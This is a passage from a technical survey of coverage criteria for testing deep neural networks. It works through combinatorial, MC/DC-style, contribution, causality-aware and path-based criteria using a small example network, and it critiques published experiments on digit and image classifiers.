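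The same three inputs give full neuron coverage, but their dense coverage is 17/24, or 70.8%, and their sparse coverage is zero. Sparse coverage has to be zero here because three inputs can show at most three of a pair's four states. Every input puts each pair into exactly one state, so a single test already achieves 25% dense coverage, and that is the right baseline for the two-way measure.

Some joint states may be unreachable. B3 is inactive only if a1 is at least 4·a2 + 9·a3. In that case B1, which is 2·a1 − 7·a2 + a3, is at least a2 + 19·a3, so it can't be negative. B1 and B3 are therefore inactive together only on the input (0, 0), where every neuron is exactly zero, and the same is true of B2 and B3. If a neuron at zero counts as inactive, the inputs (0, 0) and (−1, −0.5) complete all 24 states. If it counts as active, as Sun and colleagues treat it, no test suite can cover more than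 22 of the 24 states, which limits sparse coverage to 4 of 6. A tester can work out this limit by hand for a network this small, but for a large one it is usually unknown how far below 100% the limit is.

### How the number of requirements grows

A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs with four states each, or 1,998,000 two-way states. It has about 166 million triples with eight states each, or about 1.33 billion three-way states. Dividing each neuron's output into ten sections instead of two would raise the number of two-way states to about 50 million.

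The number of tests need not grow nearly as fast, because each test covers one combination of states for every pair. If a tester could switch neurons on and off at will, 22 tests would cover all pairs in the layer. The tester would give each neuron a different ten-digit binary number. Each of the first ten tests would activate the neurons with a 1 in one digit position, and each of the next ten would activate those with a 0 in that position. Any two neurons differ in at least one digit, so each would be active without the other at least once. One test with all neurons active and one with none active would cover the remaining combinations. But a tester controls only the network's input, and the weights determine which activation patterns an input can produce. In classical combinatorial testing, the tester sets the parameters directly, which is much of why the method needs few tests there.

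*DeepCT* limits the number of combinations by using only two states per neuron, combining neurons only within a layer, and setting t to 2 in its experiments. The smaller of its two networks has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, which gives 4,528 pairs and 18,112 combinations of states. There would be 50,880 if pairs could span layers, and about 706,000 for three-way combinations within layers. Ma and colleagues work layer by layer because, in image networks, early layers tend to respond to edges and corners and later ones to textures and parts of objects. They therefore examine each layer separately, like a slice in a computed tomography scan. Other researchers reduce the number of combinations by using only the neurons most relevant to the network's output.

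### Results on two digit classifiers

Ma and colleagues tried the criteria on two MNIST digit classifiers, one with three hidden layers and one with five, each with a test accuracy of about 97.5%. They took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly and made 10,000 random variants of each, shifting every pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced adversarial examples for 266 of the images on at least one network.

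They set those 266 aside and drew 50 of the remaining images. For each one, they worked through the layers in order, using a linear-programming solver to search for the smallest change to the image that would produce a joint state not yet covered. The table gives averages per image, and all values except the number of tests are percentages. Coverage is for neuron pairs in all hidden layers.

| Network | Tests | Sparse | Dense | (0.75, 2)-completeness | Number of tests | Adversarial |
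|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Random | 2.3 | 35.0 | 3.8 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 3 layers | Solver, layer 1 | 60.3 | 81.6 | 71.0 | 4,073 | 0.3 |
| 3 layers | Solver, layers 1–2 | 76.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 6,768 | 2.2 |
| 3 layers | Solver, layers 1–3 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 8,032 | 9.9 |
| 5 layers | Random | 1.2 | 32.6 | 2.1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5 layers | Solver, layer 1 | 47.0 | 75.1 | 61.5 | 8,547 | 1.9 |
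| 5 layers | Solver, layers 1–5 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 13,351 | 10.0 |

The solver's tests included adversarial examples for all 50 images on both networks. Ma and colleagues conclude that combinatorial testing is a promising direction.

The coverage figures show how little random noise disturbs a network. Dense coverage was 35%, compared with 25% from a single test. In the three-layer network, (0.5, 2)-completeness under random testing was 33.75%, so about two thirds of the pairs stayed in a single joint state through all 10,000 variants of an image.

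The comparison of adversarial examples is much weaker evidence for the criteria. Random testing found none because Ma and colleagues had removed every image on which it succeeded. The two sets of tests also came from different generators, and a solver that pushes neurons across their thresholds might find adversarial examples whichever criterion set its targets. A fairer experiment would have used the same solver with a simpler criterion, such as activating each neuron once.

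In the three-layer network, covering the last layer added about 1,260 tests per image. By a rough calculation from the averages, about half of these were adversarial, compared with well under 1% of the tests for the first layer. Ma and colleagues suggest that some layers may need more intensive testing than others. But the solver reached the last layer only after the easier states had been covered, and the remaining states may simply require larger changes to the image. Ma and colleagues also warn that solvers of this kind may not scale to networks of practical size.

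### Recording which neurons are strongest

*DeepGauge* measures the joint behaviour of neurons by ranking their outputs within each layer. For each input, it identifies the k neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of all neurons that have been among these k for at least one test. Top-k neuron patterns counts the distinct patterns that the tests produce, where a pattern is the top k neurons of every layer for one input, regardless of their order within the top k.

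In the second hidden layer of the small network, the strongest neuron is B2 on P and Q and B3 on R, so top-1 coverage is 2/3, with two patterns. With k = 2, the three inputs give {B1, B2}, {B2, B3} and {B1, B3}, which is full coverage and all three possible patterns. The definition does not specify how to break ties, such as the one in the first layer, where A1 and A3 both output 1 on R.

Coverage based on neuron ranks or on/off states doesn't depend on the overall size of the outputs. It rises only when an input produces new relations between neurons. Multiplying an input to this network by ten, which was enough to cover corner-case regions, changes neither the order of the neurons nor which ones are active.

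Ma and colleagues measured both criteria in the *DeepGauge* experiments, with 10,000 ordinary test images for the LeNet networks and 5,000 for the other two:

| Network | Top-1 coverage (%) | Top-3 coverage (%) | Top-1 patterns | Top-3 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 61.5 | 92.3 | 76 | 3,716 |
| LeNet-5 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 1,136 | 9,684 |
| VGG-19 | 58.8 | 81.6 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.8 | 42.3 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

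On the large networks, the 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns, even with k = 1. With so many layers, almost any two images differ in the strongest neuron somewhere, so the pattern count is close to the number of distinct images. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples from one attack raised it to as many as 9,998. Ma and colleagues think such increases hint that tests with new patterns are more likely to find defects, but 5,000 more ordinary photographs would probably have raised the count nearly as much. Top-k coverage has the opposite problem on small networks, where new images may not raise it at all. LeNet-1's top-3 coverage stayed at 92.3% whichever attack's images they added.

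The layer-wise measure of Yuan and colleagues keeps the sizes that ranks and on/off states throw away.

### Combining states within and between layers

Sekhon and Fleming (2019) object that *DeepCT* leaves out the relation between one layer and the next. For example, adding input S to P, Q and R leaves dense coverage at 17/24, because S puts the first hidden layer into the same states as P and the second into the same states as Q. But S is the only one of the four inputs on which A1 is active and B1 is not.

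Their criterion groups neurons into triplets, two from one layer and one from the next, and requires two-way coverage of each triplet. Of the three pairs in a triplet, one lies within a layer, as in *DeepCT*, and the other two each link a condition neuron to the decision neuron it feeds. For the triplet A1, A2 and B1, the inputs P, Q and R cover three states of A1 with A2 and three of A2 with B1, but only two of A1 with B1, because A1 and B1 are either both active or both inactive on each of these inputs. Adding S covers a third state of A1 with B1. The criterion records which states have occurred together and does not require a test to show that A1 caused B1 to change.

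Sekhon and Fleming tried the criterion on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. Ten random inputs averaged 8.9% coverage under the criterion and 30.5% neuron coverage. With 550 inputs generated to raise coverage, these rose to 31% and 98.5%. LeNet-1 reached only about 11.6% with 550 inputs because most inputs activated all its neurons, leaving three of the four states of a pair unseen. Some of those states may be impossible, so low coverage means that the criterion is hard to satisfy, but not necessarily that the tests were poor.

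Sekhon and Fleming also report that 483 of the 550 inputs (87.8%) exposed wrong behaviour, and compare this with less than 10% for *DeepCT*. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because Sekhon and Fleming's generator searched for inputs on which several networks disagree. They counted each disagreement as an error, although they criticise this way of judging answers elsewhere in the paper. The high rate may be due more to the search than to the coverage criterion.

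Triplets are also numerous. LeNet-5 has 651,720 of them, and each update took about two seconds. Two adjacent fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each would have nearly 500 million. Sekhon and Fleming had not tried the method on networks larger than LeNet-5.

### Combinations of learned input features

Another group of researchers applies combinatorial testing to inputs, as it was originally used. Pixels are unsuitable as parameters because there are too many of them and a single pixel means almost nothing. The researchers instead train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. These numbers, called latent variables, often correspond to features such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. Training also pushes each variable towards a standard normal distribution, so its range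 is easy to divide into equally probable sections.

Byun and Rayadurgam defined a criterion of this kind in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), which requires a test suite to contain an input for every combination of sections across all the latent variables. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call it manifold combination coverage and illustrate it with two latent variables of ten sections each. A suite of 45 digit images, from which they had deliberately left out all 2s and 6s, covered 34 of the 100 combinations. Some of the uncovered combinations were where those digits belonged. A tester can use the decoder to turn an uncovered combination into an image and see what kind of test is missing, which isn't possible with an uncovered pair of neurons.

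Byun and colleagues object to neuron coverage because it's unclear what an uncovered neuron means or what a tester should do about it, and because coverage depends on details of the network that have nothing to do with the tests. For instance, the sigmoid activation function always gives a positive output, so one input achieves nearly full neuron coverage at threshold zero. Under *DeepCT*'s definition, a layer of such neurons would stay at 25% two-way dense coverage however many tests were run. Developers also retrain networks constantly, and each change to the weights or layers can invalidate earlier measurements. Coverage of latent variables stays the same whichever network is under test, but it can't reveal a weakness peculiar to one network's internal workings, and Byun and colleagues recommend using both kinds of criteria.

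In their experiments on nine networks, they built each test suite by keeping only the inputs that raised coverage under a given criterion. Manifold coverage selected the most failures on steering-angle prediction, where the tests came from different conditions than the training data. On digits and small photographs, neither manifold coverage nor the criteria based purely on neuron outputs were clearly better than random selection. On the steering task, the manifold coverage suites also matched the mix of cases in the training data more closely, with a balance score of about 0.8 compared with 0.64 for random selection (1 is a perfect match).

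Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, point out that covering every combination is impractical, since some of their autoencoders would have about 10⁸¹ of them, so they use t-way combinations instead. Their method first discards tests that a separate detector classifies as unlike the training data. It then encodes the rest, ignores latent variables that carry almost no information, and counts the t-way combinations of sections of the remaining variables that the tests cover. It divides that count by the number of feasible combinations, which can be calculated because the latent variables follow a roughly known distribution. In their small example, the detector rejects one of four images, which is entirely black, and the other three cover 11 of 20 sections across five latent variables, for a one-way coverage of 55%.

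Their central objection to *DeepCT* is that the outputs of a hidden layer have no known distribution. These outputs can form any shape, so nobody can calculate which joint states are feasible, although this was possible for B1 and B3. They also object that neuron criteria reward unrealistic inputs, which their own method gives no credit.

Dola and colleagues ran the kind of control that *DeepGauge* lacked. Using artificial images of simple shapes, they measured how much coverage rose when they added images with a new feature value, such as a new size, and when they added about nine times as many images without one. Before coverage levelled off, the new feature values raised it more in 585 of 750 comparisons. This is good evidence that the measure responds to variety and not just the number of tests. The comparison failed for orientation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter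 turn.

Their evidence on faults is weaker. They found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs, but each test suite contained the previous one plus new images, so both numbers could only rise and a correlation near 1 was almost guaranteed. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, later examined the relation on seven networks and six image datasets. The relation was strong but mostly far from linear, and its shape differed widely between networks, so a given coverage figure doesn't translate directly into a rate of detected faults. They then used each network's training data to fit a separate model that predicts this rate from coverage. The predictions were off by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the error of predictions based on how many deliberately altered copies of the network a test suite exposed.

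Measuring combinations of features instead of neurons still leaves open how many features a failure involves. Dola and colleagues chose three-way combinations because two-way coverage levelled off too early, not because of evidence about faults. Their coverage score also still depends on a trained network, the autoencoder, and the same tests received noticeably different scores with different autoencoders. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extracts features from the hidden layers of the tested network itself instead of using a separate autoencoder. It measures which intervals of each feature the tests reach and whether the tests exercise the assumed dependencies between features. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses combinations of latent variables to produce new tests instead of scoring existing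 ones.

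## Coverage of one neuron's influence on another, modelled on MC/DC

Influence criteria require tests in which a neuron and a neuron it feeds both change. Combination criteria record only which states occur together on one input. In the small network, for example, A1 and B1 both switch off from P to Q, but dense coverage would be the same if the two changes were unrelated. In ordinary software, MC/DC shows the effect of a condition by comparing two tests. Sun and colleagues adapted this method to neural networks in 2018 and revised their version in 2019.

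### Neurons as conditions and decisions

An MC/DC decision combines several conditions into one true-or-false result, and a neuron combines the outputs of the layer before it into one number. Sun and colleagues therefore treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. B1 is a decision with the conditions A1, A2 and A3, and it is also a condition for the neurons of the output layer. Each test requirement is a pair of one condition neuron and one decision neuron. The small network has nine such pairs between its hidden layers, while two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million.

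The definitions also allow sets of neurons, which Sun and colleagues call features, in place of single neurons. A feature changes sign only if all its neurons do, and keeps its sign only if none change, so a feature in which half the neurons switch does neither. On VGG16, a large network for ImageNet photographs, they used single neurons as decisions and arbitrary sets of up to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of a layer's neurons as conditions. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, too many to test, so they drew 2,000 feature pairs at random. Feature coverage therefore depends on which sets the tester picked, and an arbitrary set may not correspond to anything the network has learned.

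### Sign changes and value changes

Sun and colleagues define two kinds of change in a neuron's value. In a sign change, the neuron is active for one of two inputs and inactive for the other. In a value change, its value before the activation function differs significantly between the two inputs. The tester defines "significantly" by choosing a value function, which takes a neuron and two inputs x and y and returns true or false. Sun and colleagues give these examples, where d is a number the tester sets:

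```
absolute change:  |u(x) − u(y)| ≥ d
relative change:  u(x)/u(y) > d   or   u(x)/u(y) < 1/d
upper bound:      u(y) > d
```

The condition neuron and the decision neuron can each change in two ways, so there are four criteria, one for each combination. The condition neuron's change comes first in each criterion's name.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in the condition neuron's layer | Decision neuron |
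|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | changes sign | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |
| Value-value (VV) | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |

The other neurons in the decision neuron's layer may change freely. Coverage is the share of neuron pairs for which the test suite contains two inputs that satisfy every condition in the row.

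SS coverage is the closest of the four to MC/DC. VS coverage adds cases where a decision neuron switches but no neuron in the previous layer does, as happens with B1 between P and S. The other two criteria deal with decision neurons that change a lot without switching. Sun and colleagues included them because a network's label depends on the sizes of the outputs in its last hidden layer, and an adversarial example may change those sizes without turning any neuron on or off.

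The tester has considerable freedom in choosing the value functions. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for SV coverage and to grow at least fivefold for VV coverage, choices they describe as empirical. For VV coverage, they left the condition neuron's value function unspecified, partly to save time. Without that function, the definition doesn't depend on which condition neuron is in the pair. Any two inputs that cover one pair therefore cover every pair formed by the same decision neuron and a neuron that feeds it, so the percentage measures coverage of decision neurons rather than pairs.

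### The small network under the four criteria

With 1 for active and 0 for inactive, P, Q, R and the fourth input S = (0.1, −0.2) put the neurons into these states:

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Among P, Q and R, only P and Q differ in exactly one first-layer sign. P and R differ in two, and Q and R differ in all three. A1, B1 and B3 change sign between P and Q. These two inputs therefore cover the pairs A1–B1 and A1–B3, so SS coverage is 2/9, or 22.2%. The same three inputs give full neuron coverage, which SS coverage subsumes.

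S does not raise SS coverage. It differs from Q only in A1, but the second layer has the same signs on both inputs. It does contribute to the other three criteria. If a value change means that a value grows or shrinks by a factor of more than two, the four inputs give these results:

| Criterion | Pairs covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SS | A1–B1, A1–B3 | 22.2% |
| VS | A2–B1, A2–B3, A3–B1, A3–B3 | 44.4% |
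| SV | A1–B1, A1–B2, A1–B3 | 33.3% |
| VV | A2–B2, A3–B2 | 22.2% |

Full SS coverage is possible in this network. The inputs (1, 0.5), (1, 2), (−1, 1), (−2, −1) and (−20, −1), together with P, Q and S, cover all nine pairs.

In a larger network, ordinary inputs seldom form a usable pair. If each neuron in a 100-neuron layer has a 10% chance of differing in state between two images, independently of the other neurons, about 3 in 10,000 pairs of images differ in exactly one neuron. With a 20% chance, this falls to about 1 in 200 million. Sun and colleagues therefore used a solver to construct suitable inputs, and covered between 87% and 100% of the neuron pairs in ten digit classifiers. Pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover.

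They also tried a shorter list of requirements, which keeps a pair only if its weight is among the ten largest in absolute value leading into the decision neuron. They reasoned that condition neurons with larger weights probably have more influence. A network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons has 2,860 pairs between those layers, and this rule leaves 850. On the ten digit classifiers, both the coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed within four percentage points of the results for the full list. In the small network, keeping only the largest weight into each decision neuron would leave A2–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, and P, Q and R cover none of these pairs.

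### Whether the condition neuron made the difference

MC/DC is valuable because it shows that a condition affects the decision independently. Sun and colleagues likewise describe SS coverage as evidence that the condition's sign change "independently affects" the sign of the decision. A companion paper, *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), explains that the other neurons must keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent". In the first version of their own paper, Sun, Huang and their co-authors called their criteria the first able to capture and quantify causal relations in a network.

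But SS coverage fixes only the signs of the other condition neurons, and an active neuron can output any positive number. Between P and Q, A2 counts as unchanged because it is active on both inputs, even though its output rises from 0.02 to 2. Since a neuron's value is a weighted sum, it is easy to calculate how much each neuron contributed to a change, but Sun and colleagues do not do this for their example.

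| Decision neuron | Change from P to Q | From A1 | From A2 | From A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −14.64 | −0.78 | −13.86 | 0 |
| B2 | +10.71 | −1.17 | +11.88 | 0 |
| B3 | +8.31 | +0.39 | +7.92 | 0 |

The pair A1–B1 counts as covered, but about 95% of the change in B1 came from A2. The pair A1–B2, which P and Q cover under SV, is worse because B2 grew ninefold even though the change in A1 pushed B2 down.

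A1 does have an effect, since B1 would be inactive on P without it. But starting from Q, raising A1's output to its value on P would only move B1 from −14 to −13.22, leaving it inactive. Comparing P with Q can't distinguish these two cases. The problem doesn't arise in a Boolean decision, because when two tests differ in only one condition, switching that condition turns either test into the other.

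Some pairs of inputs do isolate one neuron's influence. If the input (3, −1) replaces P, A1's output changes from 11 to 0, while A2 outputs 2 on both inputs and A3 outputs 0 on both. B1 then changes from 8 to −14, entirely because of A1. This pair of inputs covers the same two neuron pairs as P and Q, so the SS figure is again 22.2%, and a reader of the coverage report couldn't tell which pair of inputs isolates A1's influence.

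The solver doesn't produce clean comparisons by preference either, because it minimises the change to the input. If distance is the larger of the two coordinate changes, the smallest change from Q that covers A1–B1 leads to about (0.67, −0.33). B1 rises by 14 between these inputs, and A2 accounts for 9.3 of that.

SS coverage can even count a connection that has no effect at all. Take a decision neuron with two condition neurons, whose outputs are a and b:

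```
u = 0·a + b − 3
```

On one input, a = 0 and b = 1, so u = −2 and the decision neuron is inactive. On another, a = 2 and b = 5, so u = 2 and it is active. The first condition neuron and the decision neuron have changed sign, and the second condition neuron has not. The two inputs therefore cover the pair that includes a, whose weight is zero, but not the pair that includes b, which caused the whole change but stayed positive. Sun and colleagues note that neurons without a connection have no causal effect on each other, but a connection with weight zero has no effect either. Exact zeros may be rare in a trained network, but the same thing happens if the weight is 0.001, or if it is −0.1, in which case the increase in a lowers u. The ten-largest-weights rule removes many of the weakest connections, but it does not stop other neurons from causing the change.

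In ordinary MC/DC, a decision receives only the truth value of each condition. In the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c is not 4), the variable a may go from 5 to 500 between two tests, but the decision receives "true" both times. Holding a condition fixed therefore fixes everything the decision receives from it. A decision neuron receives each condition neuron's numerical output, which can change even when its sign is held fixed. SS coverage would isolate the effect of a condition neuron if neurons sent only 0 or 1, as in a network with a step function in place of ReLU. Even masking MC/DC rules out changes in other conditions that influence the outcome, but SS coverage allows such changes in other neurons.

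A sign change also means less in a ReLU network than in a Boolean decision. If a neuron's value before the ReLU moves from −0.001 to 0.001, its sign changes but its output rises by only 0.001. The output could also rise from 1 to 100 without a sign change.

The two criteria based on value changes in the condition neuron can also count a pair as covered when the condition neuron had no effect on the other neuron. This happens because Sun and colleagues' example functions use the value before ReLU, which can vary widely while the neuron's output stays at zero. Their illustration of VV coverage compares R with the input (0.1, 0.5) and lists A2–B3 among the covered pairs. A2 has the values −2 and −1 on these inputs, so its output is zero both times and it cannot have affected B3. A3–B1 and A3–B3 in the VS row of the table have the same problem, because A3 is inactive on both P and S. A value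 function that used the outputs after ReLU would correct this.

The independence problem is harder to correct in practice. A stricter criterion could require the outputs of the other condition neurons to stay the same, within a small tolerance. In the small network, inputs that meet this requirement exist for all nine pairs. But each additional active neuron held at an exact value removes one of the input's degrees of freedom, so the requirement generally becomes impossible to meet once a layer has more active neurons than the input has values.

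SS coverage may still be useful for choosing tests. It requires inputs that are almost alike in one layer and differ in the next, and on digit images it rose as the tests included more kinds of digit. Evidence of any benefit has to come from experiments, though, because the argument from MC/DC does not carry over. Sekhon and Fleming claim a similar independence for their triplet criterion, which doesn't even fix the signs of the other neurons.

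### Contribution coverage

Testers can measure one neuron's influence on another using the weights, which they already know. *DeepCon* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2021) argues that a neuron with a large output may matter less to the next layer than one with a smaller output and a larger weight. It defines a neuron's contribution to a neuron in the next layer as its output times the weight between them. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the receiving neuron's value, so a tester can calculate the contributions from a single input instead of comparing two.

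The method works backwards from the output layer, where only the neuron with the largest value counts as active for a given input. The tester calculates every contribution to this neuron, leaves out those that are zero, and rescales the rest so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Contributions above a threshold t are active, and so are the neurons that sent them. The tester repeats the procedure for each of those neurons, layer by layer, back to the input layer. Contribution coverage is the share of connections whose contribution was active in at least one test.

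Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, which has 15 connections. The three hidden neurons affect the winning output neuron as follows:

| Hidden neuron | Output | Weight | Contribution | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the contributions of hidden neurons 2 and 3 are active. Hidden neuron 1 has the largest output, but its contribution is not active. Four of the nine connections from the input layer are also active, so this one input covers 6 of 15 connections, or 40%.

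Contribution coverage fully handles the zero-weight example, since 0 × 2 is zero and zero contributions never count. It also measures each neuron's share directly, so A2 cannot cause A1 to count as active. But a neuron can contribute without affecting the outcome. If ten neurons each add 1 to a neuron whose value is 10, removing any one of them leaves the receiving neuron active. The rescaling can also mislead, because it always turns the smallest contribution into 0. In the table, hidden neuron 1 supplies 0.20 of a total of 0.76, more than a quarter, but its rescaled contribution is 0.

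The method is weakest where one neuron suppresses another. On input S, A1 adds 0.4 to B1 and A2 subtracts 2.8, so A2 is the reason B1 is off. But B1 then sends zero to the output layer, so the backward procedure never reaches it and doesn't record the suppression. If B1 is active, any non-zero contribution from A2 is negative and therefore the smallest of the three, so it becomes 0 and can't exceed the threshold. No test can cover the connection from A2 to B1, even though its weight of −7 has the second largest absolute value in that layer. The same applies to the single negative weight leading into each of B2 and B3, which limits contribution coverage between the two hidden layers to 6 of 9 connections. Zhou and colleagues observed a related effect in their experiments, where contributions through negative weights rarely exceeded a high threshold.

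They measured contribution coverage on three LeNet digit classifiers and on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, using up to 10,000 ordinary test images. It rose more slowly than neuron coverage. With 100 images, it was below 88% on ResNet-50, where neuron coverage had reached about 98%. They emphasise that it did not reach 100% on any network. But with t = 0, the full test sets left only between 0.2% and 1.5% of connections uncovered, so the measure can barely distinguish between large test suites. High coverage is expected at this threshold, because every non-zero contribution to an active neuron counts except the smallest. A higher threshold makes it easier to tell large test suites apart, and separate figures for each layer are more informative. With t = 0.5, 5,000 images covered 93.5% of the connections in VGG-19 but only 6% of those leading into the output layer, where each image can cover connections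 to just one of the 1,000 output neurons.

A second experiment is better evidence that contributions reflect how a network reaches its answer. Zhou and colleagues recorded which connections were active for correctly classified training images of each digit. They then flagged a new image as adversarial if too few of its active connections were among those recorded for its predicted digit. They compared this detector with a version that chose neurons by output alone, scoring both by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one.

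| Network | Using contributions | Using neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The improvement on LeNet-5 is large, but the experiment used only two small networks and one attack method. It also tested how well contributions identify unusual images, which doesn't show that a test suite with higher contribution coverage is better.

SS coverage requires the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer to keep their signs, but their output values can change. It doesn't constrain the other neurons in the decision neuron's layer. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they criticise the MC/DC-style criteria as hard to scale because a tester has to freeze the outputs of all other neurons in both layers. Freezing the outputs in the condition neuron's layer would answer the objection that SS coverage doesn't isolate that neuron's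 influence.

### Causality-aware coverage

Guo and colleagues class only two (4.2%) of the structural criteria for feedforward networks in their survey as criteria for connections. They place the MC/DC-style criteria and contribution coverage among those for paths. One of the two connection criteria is gradient vector coverage, which computes the gradients of the weights leading into the output layer for each input and counts the input as new if this set of gradients is far enough from all earlier sets. It therefore measures how much the network's sensitivity to its last weights varies across inputs, but does not list which connections the tests have exercised.

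The other is causality-aware coverage, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to *DL_CC*, the code repository for their paper, earlier criteria do not adequately represent how one neuron influences later ones, and theirs is the first to use causal inference for this purpose. Causal inference is a set of statistical methods for separating cause and effect from association. Its main difficulty is confounding, where a third quantity varies with the supposed cause and also affects the result. In the comparison of P and Q, A2 is a confounder for the pair A1–B1.

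Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, describe the procedure in detail. It starts from a causal graph in which every neuron is a point and every connection an arrow, taken directly from the network's structure. It then uses the test suite's neuron values to find out which of these arrows the data alone would reveal. In principle, an arrow between two neurons exists if they remain statistically dependent whatever set of other neurons the analysis holds constant. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut. For a condition neuron x, a decision neuron y and the other neurons v₁ to vₖ that also feed y, it computes

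```
αᵢ  = |cov(vᵢ, x)| / (|cov(v₁, x)| + … + |cov(vₖ, x)|)
vᵢ' = (1 − αᵢ) · vᵢ
y'  = the value of y calculated from x, v₁', …, vₖ'
```

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two neurons vary together across the test suite. The more a neuron varies with x, the more the method shrinks its output before recalculating y. A statistical test then checks whether x and y' are independent. If they are not, the test suite has recovered the arrow. Coverage is the number of arrows recovered divided by the number in the original graph. To reduce computation, the method can analyse only some layers. Ren and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues' finding that three are enough.

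This procedure addresses confounding directly, which none of the four MC/DC-style criteria does. In the zero-weight example, b is the only other neuron, so its α is 1 and the method removes it completely. The recalculated value is then −3 whatever the value of a, so the arrow from a correctly remains uncovered.

With more neurons, the correction is only partial. Across P, Q and R, the outputs of A1 have a covariance of −0.31 with those of A2 and 0.18 with those of A3. For the arrow from A1 to B1, this makes α about 0.63 for A2 and 0.37 for A3, so the method multiplies A2's output by 1 − 0.63, or 0.37. B1 then falls by 5.86 from P to Q instead of 14.64, but A2 still accounts for 87% of the fall, compared with 95% before. Three inputs are far too few for a real independence test, but the arithmetic is the same for a larger suite. The α values for each arrow add up to 1, so if 999 other neurons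 all varied with x to a similar degree, each α would be about 0.001 and the correction would hardly change anything. The correction works best when a few neurons cause most of the confounding.

The result also depends on the size of the test suite, since an independence test can detect weaker relations when it has more data. The weight of 2 already shows that A1 influences B1, so the independence test isn't needed for that. The percentage instead describes the test suite, and is high when the suite varies neurons separately enough for their connections to show up in the data. Measuring this is a more reasonable aim for a coverage criterion than proving causal effects in a network whose equations are known.

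Summaries of the method differ slightly. Ren and colleagues describe it as measuring the share of arrows recovered, while Guo and colleagues describe it as examining which causal arrows the tests can falsify. Ji's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, describes it more generally as measuring how well a test suite exercises the causal relations inferred among neurons.

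Ji and colleagues evaluated the criterion with varied real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a trigger that makes a tampered network give an attacker's chosen answer. *DL_CC* reports that the criterion outperformed earlier ones in various settings with moderate overhead. These experiments show that the score responds to varied and unusual inputs, but they do not directly test whether the recovered arrows reflect each neuron's own effect. Such a test would require changing one neuron's output while holding the others constant.

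## Coverage of paths through the network, modelled on control and data flow

Path coverage is the strictest of the classical control-flow criteria. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a review of test generation for ordinary software, traces it to work by Howden in 1976 and cites an estimate that it can detect about 65% of a program's faults. Path coverage is hard to apply to a feedforward network, which has no branches that send different inputs through different code, so researchers had to redefine "path".

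The most literal definition of a path, which Huang uses, is the complete pattern of active and inactive neurons. A ReLU network is a single linear function for any fixed pattern. Sun and colleagues discuss safety coverage, which requires a test for each pattern and is hard to achieve in full. Path criteria therefore use smaller units. Some are based on which neurons are active along a chain. Others use only the neurons that mattered to the network's answer, which have to be identified first.

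Paths are the largest group in the survey by Guo and colleagues, with 35.4% of the criteria for feedforward networks, but only about half of these criteria follow anything like a path. Besides the MC/DC-style criteria and contribution coverage, the group includes five versions of surprise coverage. Surprise coverage measures how far the neuron outputs for an input lie from those for the training data, divides the range of distances into buckets and counts the buckets that the tests reach.

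### Chains of active and inactive neurons

DeepPath, a set of three criteria from 2019, measures coverage of paths that run through consecutive layers, with one neuron per layer. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as treating the network as a weighted directed graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. Guo and colleagues explain that each neuron on a path is either active or inactive, and that a test covers a sequence of states if it produces exactly that sequence. The names of the criteria indicate which sequences count. Here l is the number of neurons on the path.

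| Criterion | Sequences that count | Sequences per path |
|---|---|---|
| Activated path coverage (l-SAP) | All neurons active | 1 |
| Output activated path coverage (l-OAP) | Last neuron active, the others in any state | 2^(l−1) |
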